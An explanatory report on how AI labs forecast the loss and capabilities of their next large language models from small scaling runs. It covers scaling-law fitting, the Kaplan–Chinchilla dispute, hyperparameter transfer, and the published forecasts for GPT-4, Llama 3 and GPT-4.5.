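# Predicting next-generation AI model capabilities from internal scaling experiments

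## The question, and what a lab can see before a release

AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Before a lab commits money to a large model, it trains many small ones, measures how they improve with size, and extends the curve to estimate how the large one will turn out. Its employees also work with finished models before the public can, and some employees know which computing clusters the company plans to build. This gives them information about the near future of AI that outsiders lack, though it is less clear how far ahead it lets them see.

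The question comes up whenever somebody at a lab announces that much stronger AI is near. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that when the company switched to a new model, solutions to long-open mathematical problems turned up one after another in a single Slack thread. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on his essay, he thought that something similar could happen to AI research, possibly from 2027. Pachocki had evidence from watching the model at work inside the company, but extending it from mathematics to AI research was a judgement, and somebody with the same facts could judge differently.

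### From trial runs to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Research starts with small trial runs, also called derisking runs, which account for more of a lab's work than their name suggests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models it released, including GPT-4.5. The rest went to basic research, scaling experiments, synthetic data and other work. The estimate covers one company in one year and does not show how much went to scaling experiments alone.

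Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run uses. It grows with both the size of the model and the amount of training text, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs roughly a hundred times the compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically raised training compute a hundredfold from one whole-numbered GPT to the next, though GPT-5 broke the pattern.

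A trial run yields, above all, a number called the loss. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of its training, pretraining, it goes through a vast body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. If the probability was 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A better model that gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. Certainty in the right token would bring the loss to zero. The pretraining loss is the average over all *N* tokens of a text that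 the lab kept out of the training data:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

The small gap between 0.69 and 0.51 compounds with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model that gives each right token a probability of 0.6 assigns the whole passage a probability about 83 million times higher than a model that gives each one 0.5. A program can also use a model's predictions to compress text, and better predictions make the file shorter. At a loss of 0.69 nats, each token takes one bit; at 0.51 nats, it takes about 0.74 bits. For this reason, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. The weaker model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and the stronger model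 has a perplexity of 1.67.

Staff learn from the trial runs how fast the loss falls as compute grows, and which of two recipes (the architecture, data, optimiser and settings) performs better with the same compute. They learn much less about what the large model will do for its users, because the small models fail at most of the tasks users will care about.

The large pretraining run comes next and occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Staff can check the loss against their forecast during the run, as OpenAI could with GPT-4, whose final loss it had predicted from much smaller runs. The run produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. An insider may already know something valuable at this point. Buck recalls in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood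 Research, that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release. He would have liked to know during those months that the model was better than one might have expected.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful ways of answering more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and harmless, among other things. Kaplan also points out that this stage does not affect pretraining loss, which was fixed when pretraining ended. In Raschka's account, pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training lets the model get at it, and the harness (the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools) lets the model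 apply it. Staff who follow an RL run see the success rate on the training tasks climb, but they have to test separately whether the gain carries over to anything else.

Much of that testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark is of little use for comparing models that score near the bottom or top of its range. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, successive models have moved from near the bottom to near the top. Random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 93% is the most a test-taker can legitimately reach, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

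A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, joined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They gave each model a capability number, rather like a chess player's Elo rating, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve connects them. In its simplest, logistic form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

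With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% when its capability is two units higher, and 98% when it is four units higher. A statistical procedure then finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores together, so two models can share a scale even if they haven't been tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes an index of this type, the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, describes Anthropic's own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks to external ones. A single number leaves out a lot, since a developer can tune a model to particular benchmarks, and two models with the same index may be good at different things.

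A lab does not immediately know what even a finished model can do. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own risk rules. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did, based on more evaluations rather than a scaling curve. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

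Internal use overlaps with testing and can go on for months. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) took this as typical of a growing stock of systems more advanced than anything the public could use. Staff who work with such a model every day learn things that no benchmark covers, as they did from the Slack thread. Some lessons come only after release. Buck writes that ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it.

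These stages overlap across models. While one model is in internal use, its successor may be in pretraining, and the model after that may exist only as trial runs and a budget. Employees therefore have less evidence about each later model. They can use the first, watch the training loss fall on the second, and predict the third only from a curve fitted to small experiments.

### What inside knowledge adds

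This process gives a lab three kinds of inside knowledge: the results of scaling experiments, early sight of finished models, and plans for computing clusters. The fair comparison for each is the outsider baseline, the best forecast that somebody could make from public information alone. Comparing them with total ignorance would exaggerate their value. Suppose an outsider uses past public scores to predict that the next model will score 70% on some test, and a lab uses its private data to predict 73%. If the model then scores 74%, the private data have improved the forecast by three points.

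The methods behind such a baseline can be elaborate. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared two ways to forecast benchmark scores. One predicts a score directly from a model's release date or training compute, and the other first predicts a general capability measure and then converts it into a score with an S-curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four capability metrics and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. The report attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. A straight line through the earlier points would have given forecasts that were too low. A lab's inside knowledge is most useful where it would have corrected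 such an error in the baseline in time.

Scaling results are the hardest of the three for an outsider to reconstruct, though not impossible. Researchers publish scaling laws, and anyone can study open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download. But labs have known important results before the public at least once. Buck says staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which developers use to divide compute between model size and training data, before Google DeepMind published them. Labs also treat these results as valuable. OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, but Pachocki wrote that the company had hesitated because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

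With finished models, insiders mainly have the advantage of learning earlier what everyone will know after the release. How much that is worth depends on how long the wait is and how far the model departs from the trend. Outsiders may also learn about a model before its release. Buck notes that Anthropic published evaluation results for its Mythos model a month after starting to use it internally, when it had no plans to release it, and OpenAI announced Astra's hacking ability ahead of that model's release. In November 2026, OpenAI also described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* how it was bringing in evaluators from four outside organisations, who would work on its premises and so be neither staff nor ordinary outsiders.

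Labs' plans for clusters are partly public, because data centres need land, power and a great deal of money. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI has also disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI used to estimate how many chips they hold. The public cannot see how the lab will divide those chips among experiments, training and serving customers. That division matters because a cluster limits how large a training run can be but does not determine its size. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's stock of chips was growing.

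"Insider" is a loose term. An employee of one lab learns little directly about its competitors, and labs keep some projects from most of their own staff. Buck guesses that working at a lab in a technical role closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. If he is right, a good part of that gap remains even for technical employees.

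### Loss, scores and new abilities

When lab staff say that much stronger AI is near, they are talking about what models will do, but trial runs forecast loss. Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, most of them routine, so it tends to change smoothly as compute grows, which makes it the easiest thing to forecast. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

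Predicting a benchmark score from loss also requires knowing how loss translates into right answers on that test, and how much RL and the harness will add. Those additions are large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models and found that, among models with equally good base-model loss, those released a year later scored about 7 points higher on the ECI. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would have missed that gain. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and only then began to improve. Abilities that appear this way are called emergent. If every small model in a lab's experiments has a loss above the threshold, their scores on such a task will all be near chance, and the lab will have no trend to extrapolate.

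A new kind of ability is harder still to predict, because a test for it may not exist. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, says that how models acquire new capabilities "is often difficult to predict, even for developers". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss (reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Outsiders can't easily verify this, since a lab could have made such a forecast and kept it private. But Pachocki, who would presumably know, does not claim to have one for the next step. According to KIberblick, he expects field-changing abilities once OpenAI's loss falls a little further, but says he does not know which they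 will be or whether anyone is testing for them.

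## How small training runs predict the loss of a large one

When a lab trains the same kind of model at several sizes, the loss falls smoothly as compute grows. A short formula, called a scaling law, describes the curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss with the formula L = aC^b + c, where *C* is the training compute and *b* is a negative number. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, partly because nobody can know for certain which word will follow "I really like". The rest of the loss, aC^b, is reducible, and it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute. If *b* is −0.05, each tenfold increase removes 11% of the remaining reducible loss. Researchers usually quote the exponent without its minus sign, as 0.05.

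A lab can spend its compute on a larger model or on more training text, and the formula above leaves that choice out. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one that includes it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is again the irreducible loss. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

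Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to run the token through the model, and four to work out how the parameter should change. Compute is therefore roughly 6*ND*, and on a fixed budget a larger model means less text. To find the best split, replace *D* with C/6N and look for the *N* that gives the lowest loss. At that point, shifting a little compute from size to text no longer helps. The solution is a set of power laws:

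N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)), L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, model size and training text should grow at the same rate. If a lab always chooses the best split, the two-variable formula reduces to the simpler one.

### A forecast step by step

A forecast starts with a ladder, a series of small models of increasing size. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and 12 compute budgets, each double the one before. For each budget, they trained models of several sizes and plotted loss against size. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text. The lowest loss for each budget becomes one point on the curve of loss against compute.

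Each model also needs suitable settings, or hyperparameters. The most important are the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each step. A model with bad settings has a higher loss than a model of its size should have, so its point on the chart is too high.

The lab then uses a program to search for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that bring the curve closest to all the points. It needs this search because it doesn't know the irreducible loss. If it did, it could subtract that from each run's loss and plot the logarithm of what remains against the logarithm of compute, and the points would fall on a straight line with slope *b*. Once the curve is fitted, the lab extends it to the compute of the planned model and reads off the loss.

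Porian and colleagues checked their curve with a single run of a 901-million-parameter model, using about three times the largest compute budget in the ladder. Its loss was 2.943 nats per token, in line with the trend. The ladder took 1.5 × 10^20 operations and the search for good settings another 2.0 × 10^20. Together they used less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, a large model that DeepMind announced in 2022. But the check extrapolated by only a factor of three, and a lab planning a much larger model may have to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude.

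### How errors grow with distance

An error in the exponent compounds as the prediction extends to larger amounts of compute. Suppose the reducible loss is 1.00 at small scale and a lab wants to predict it at 10,000 times the compute. An exponent of 0.045 predicts 0.66, and an exponent of 0.055 predicts 0.60. If the lower exponent is right, the lab would need nearly eight times the planned compute to reach 0.60.

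Misjudging the irreducible loss adds to this error. Suppose the small model's total loss is 2.80, of which 1.80 is irreducible. The two exponents then predict losses of 2.46 and 2.40 for the large model. A forecaster who uses the higher exponent and also puts the irreducible loss at 1.70 treats the remaining 1.10 as reducible and predicts 2.36, which widens the gap from 0.06 to 0.10.

An error that large is easy to make. For example, three runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, might have losses of 2.800, 2.691 and 2.594. The curve through these points has an irreducible loss of about 1.8. If the middle loss were 2.692 instead, the curve would have an irreducible loss of about 1.6 and a smaller exponent, which would mostly offset the lower irreducible loss at first. But at 10,000 times the compute of the largest run, the two forecasts would differ by nearly 0.02, about 17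 times the change in the middle loss.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the Chinchilla formula to 240 data points recovered from a chart that Hoffmann and colleagues had published. They estimated an irreducible loss of 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both versions of the formula give a loss of 2.53. With 100 times as many parameters and tokens, which takes 10,000 times the compute, the original gives 1.90 and the corrected version 1.96.

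The early stop also made the original fit look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Labs also use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build, and here one faulty extrapolation proved expensive. It came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27, so "big models may be more important than big data." By this rule, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model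 about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the advice seems to contradict the measurements it was based on, since the loss fell faster with more data than with more parameters. The two are consistent because a larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches a given loss with less text. Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

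Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss without an irreducible constant, so their curve falls towards zero as scale increases. They knew this trend had to end, because natural language is never fully predictable and the loss therefore cannot reach zero. They also found that their laws for compute and data would contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, so the laws had to break down by then. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher, which DeepMind announced in 2021, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train.

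Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways. All three estimates showed that size and text should grow at about the same rate, which meant Gopher was four times too large for its compute budget. To test this, the team used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam against Gopher's 60.0%, and beat it on nearly every other test. Kaplan's law, extended to the same budget, would have given a model of roughly 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens.

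Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter run. The learning rate had not yet come down at that point, so the loss was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached.

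This turned out to be a small part of the explanation. Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The best model size grows as a power of compute, and Kaplan's own figure for the exponent was 0.88, which a correction for batch size lowered to 0.73.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84–0.86 |
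| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

The final layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Leaving it out of the compute count hardly matters for a large model, but it accounts for most of the compute in the smallest ones. The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire best run for some small models. With a batch of half a million tokens, small models took only a few hundred steps, probably too few to train them well.

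In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) explained most of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents with almost no new training runs. They used Chinchilla's formula to generate artificial loss curves for models of the sizes Kaplan had studied, then counted parameters as Kaplan had, leaving out the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers the model can work with. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. As a check, they trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.74 without the embeddings and 0.49 with them.

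The same exercise cleared up a disagreement about how fast the loss itself falls with compute. Kaplan's exponent was 0.057, while Chinchilla's was between 0.155 and 0.178, depending on the version of the formula. When Pearce and Song fitted a curve with no constant for irreducible loss to Chinchilla-style data at Kaplan's scale, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. The two exponents had looked incompatible mainly because Kaplan's measured how fast the total loss falls, while Chinchilla's measured only the reducible part.

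A power law can fit a small ladder of training runs closely and still extrapolate wrongly. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's method, the power law explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size, so a forecaster could not have told from the fit that the extrapolation was wrong.

Porian and colleagues note that developers increasingly train medium-sized models on more text than Chinchilla's ratio calls for, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. To forecast the loss of a model trained this way, a lab needs the two-variable formula or a ladder trained at the same ratio as that model.

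### How much tuning a small model needs

If poor settings can bend the curve, a lab needs to know how hard to search for good ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most researchers search far too little. The team, from Meta and New York University, fitted scaling laws to models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. It used models of 67 and 134 million to make choices about the method and kept the 268 million size for the final test.

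The team drew random combinations of seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size and warm-up length. It tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. It then checked what smaller searches would have shown. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256.

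With the full search, the forecast for the 268-million-parameter model was off by about 0.0045 bits per character. At four characters per token, that is roughly 0.01 nats per token, a very good result. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error on the test model by 98%. How parameters were counted made little difference, which seems to conflict with the explanations of the Kaplan result. But Lourie and colleagues were predicting loss, whereas the dispute was about how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. Their smallest models were also much larger than Kaplan's, which went down to 768 parameters.

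Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Porian and colleagues likewise found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the loss of their smallest runs by up to 0.5 nats per token but barely changed the larger ones. A lab that does too little tuning will therefore tend to overstate the loss of its smallest models, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic.

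Lourie and colleagues also derive how much an error in one measurement changes the forecast. Suppose a lab trains four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and forecasts the loss at 10,000 times the compute of the largest. Suppose also that it knows the irreducible loss exactly. If the measured reducible loss of the smallest model is 1% too high, the forecast will be about 1.4% too low. A 1% error in the largest model shifts the forecast by 1.9% in the same direction. Errors in the two middle models matter less.

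The researchers accept that their method cannot extrapolate very far. The test model was about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit, which means about 64 times the compute. When they fitted several laws to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied greatly. They advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated final loss.

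Their own case study shows why. They compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. "Pre-norm" networks have these layers before each main block of computation, and "post-norm" networks have them after it. Pre-norm did better across the sizes they tested. When they fitted each design with its own irreducible loss, the curves crossed beyond that range, predicting that post-norm would do better in larger networks. When they fitted both designs with the same irreducible loss, pre-norm was still predicted to do better. They preferred pre-norm because it did better at the sizes they tested and was easier to tune.

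A well-funded lab can reduce how far it has to extrapolate by adding larger models to its ladder of training runs. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, one run at 1 billion parameters takes about as much compute as 1,000 runs at 34 million. Few outsiders can pay for many runs of that size, so a lab's private ladder is likely to be most valuable there.

### Carrying settings up to the large model

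A lab can't try 256 combinations of settings on a model that occupies a data centre for months, so it has to take the settings from smaller models. But the best values may change with size, and the learning rate is the clearest example. Each unit in a network adds up signals from all the units in the previous layer. A training step changes many of those signals in a coordinated way, so the same learning rate changes the total more in a wider layer, and a rate that suits a narrow model can make a wide one unstable.

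Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, corrects for this. Yang and colleagues, including OpenAI's Pachocki, published it in 2021. It scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount in a narrow model as in a wide one. With Adam, the usual optimiser, a hidden layer 16 times as wide gets one sixteenth of the learning rate. The lab can then tune the base learning rate on a narrow model and use it for the wide one.

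The alternative is to predict how the best learning rate and batch size change as models grow. Porian and colleagues searched for the best values on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted a power law to each setting, and used the laws to choose settings for larger models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had done something similar. The two sets of laws gave batch sizes within 60% of each other, but their learning rates differed by a factor of two to three.

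Such a discrepancy may do little harm in a large model. Lourie and colleagues think many transfer methods work reasonably well because larger models are less sensitive to their settings. They also tried formulas for how the whole landscape of settings changes with size, but none captured the details, and one that ignored size altogether was hard to beat.

### The same recipe and the same data

These predictions assume that the large model is a bigger copy of the small ones. The constants in a scaling law hold only for the training recipe they were fitted to. Kaplan and colleagues noted that theirs depended on the vocabulary and tokenisation. If a lab changes the architecture or the optimiser after the small runs, the old curve no longer applies and the lab needs a new ladder. It cannot train one for a model several years away, because nobody has settled on that model's recipe yet.

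The data matter just as much. DeepSeek found that with better text, the best split of compute shifts towards larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues got a result much closer to Chinchilla's on one of the datasets DeepSeek used, and suspect that DeepSeek ran out of fresh text there and repeated some. Repetition is also a separate problem, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that never went through the data more than once. A lab that has to reuse text for its largest model is outside those conditions.

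Lourie and colleagues limit their method to experiments that hold the data fixed. Two models trained on different text can reach the same loss and still differ in what they can do. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that even with the data fixed, average loss can fall smoothly while scores rise on some tasks, stall on others and drop on a few.

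## Forecasts published for particular models: GPT-4, Llama 3 and GPT-4.5

Labs seldom publish their forecasts for particular large models. OpenAI did for GPT-4 in March 2023 and Meta did for Llama 3 in July 2024, but both released the forecast together with the result. The team behind GPT-4.5 talked about its methods in April 2025 without giving a predicted figure. In 2026, a small open project called Marin posted its forecasts before its models had finished training.

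### GPT-4

OpenAI described two forecasts in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One was of the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase, a large body of text not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a scaling law with an irreducible loss term to smaller models trained by the same method with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI says it made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and that the forecast predicted the final loss with high accuracy.

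Outsiders can see the match on a chart but can do little to check it. They can't refit the curve because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and training compute secret, and the chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. The model writes many programs for each problem, and its pass rate is the share of them that work. OpenAI found that the pass rate roughly followed this formula:

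−E_P[log(pass rate(*C*))] = α × *C*^(−k)

*C* is the training compute, E_P is an average over a set of problems *P*, and α and *k* are positive constants. If the left-hand side is 3.0 for a small model and *k* is 0.1, then with 1,000 times the compute it falls to 1.5, and the typical pass rate rises from 5% to 22%.

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model passes one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, its ordinary average is 25.5% but its geometric mean is only 7%. Going from 1% to 2% on the hard problem raises the geometric mean as much as going from 50% to 100% on the easy one. This makes small models more informative, because their slight progress on hard problems shows up clearly. People usually quote the ordinary average, on which GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. OpenAI published no forecast for that measure.

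The logarithm is also undefined for a pass rate of zero, so OpenAI had to restrict the formula to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given enough attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems, where a larger model was most likely to show an ability that the smaller ones lacked. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The chart in the report covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It did not say how much worse, or why.

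OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. The registration was internal, so the only evidence for its date is OpenAI's own statement.

The same report describes a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was the right decision. For example, someone who accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10 has made a bad decision, even if they happen to win. Earlier models had become worse at this task as they grew, so a forecaster extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did better. Other researchers had recently seen similar reversals, so a careful forecaster might have doubted the trend, but would still have needed some way to predict the model size at which it would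 reverse.

OpenAI also reported GPT-4's results on more than thirty exams but gave no forecast for any of them. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test-takers, up from around the bottom tenth for GPT-3.5. Someone trying to anticipate GPT-4's effect on the world would have cared more about that jump than about the model's loss on OpenAI's codebase.

### Llama 3

Meta's Llama team trained a series of smaller models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations. The team first used them to choose the size of its largest model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). For a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the scaling law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

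Such a long extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Meta gives the law for the number of tokens as 0.29 × *C*^0.53, but those rounded constants yield only about 10.5 trillion tokens. An exponent of 0.538 raises the result to nearly 17 trillion. However, the curve of loss against model size became flatter at larger compute budgets, so a moderately wrong choice of model size would have raised the loss only slightly.

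Meta then forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. It did this in two steps:

1. It measured how much probability each small model gave to the correct answers, expressed as a negative log-likelihood, and fitted a straight line showing how this improved with compute.
2. It fitted an S-curve that converts the log-likelihood into the share of questions answered correctly.

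Meta could not determine the shape of the upper part of the S-curve from the small models alone, so it added data from its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of Llama 3's compute. Those models had a different tokeniser and different training data, so Meta was assuming that the relationship between likelihood and accuracy would hold despite these differences.

The forecast extrapolated about 3,800-fold in compute and came out slightly too low. That is a good result, but ARC Challenge was easy to forecast by 2024. The fully trained 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 94.8%, and OpenAI had reported 96.3% for GPT-4 more than a year earlier. An outsider who guessed that Meta's largest model would match GPT-4 would have missed by less than a point. Meta's method might have beaten that guess by more on a harder test,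 but Meta reported results on many benchmarks and showed a forecast only for ARC Challenge.

Meta also did not say when it made the forecast. The team points out that the method would have worked before training began, but Meta published the prediction only after the model was finished.

In another experiment in the same paper, gains measured on a small model did not carry over to a large one. Near the end of training, Meta added high-quality mathematical data, including the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on the benchmarks' validation questions by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta took this to mean that the large model could already reason well enough without training on such questions. A forecast for the large model that included the small model's gains would have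 been too high.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, and described it in *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) as its "largest and best model for chat yet". In an April video, chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model's training with three of the staff responsible for it, Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam.

The GPT-4.5 team had aimed for ten times the compute of GPT-4, which is why the name went up by half a step. It prepared with several very large derisking runs, according to excerpts transcribed in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes by a critic of the model. Loss was the main target. The speakers distrusted public benchmarks because a model trained on most of the internet may have seen the questions, and a change that only helps it memorise can then look like an improvement. As with GPT-4, their best test was OpenAI's own codebase.

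OpenAI's team was confident that it could predict GPT-4.5's loss, but other parts of the run surprised it. The model needed more chips than any one cluster could supply, so OpenAI had to train it across several. One speaker recalled that the estimated time to completion was at one point something like two years, and fell as the team fixed problems. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a rare fault in a basic summing function took a long time to find. Asked how often the run looked bad and then turned out fine, a speaker said about half the time.

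None of this is a published forecast. The team said that loss was predictable but gave no predicted or measured loss. It also described the benefits of a lower loss in terms that are hard to test, such as more common sense and a better grasp of nuance.

The model's reception was mixed. Hours before the release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was proof that "we can continue the scaling paradigm". The critic who transcribed the video called it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* noted the model's deep knowledge of the world and low rate of made-up facts, but judged its benchmark results relatively weak and broadly surpassed by those of the much cheaper GPT-4.1.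 When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April, it announced that it would soon stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers to free up chips.

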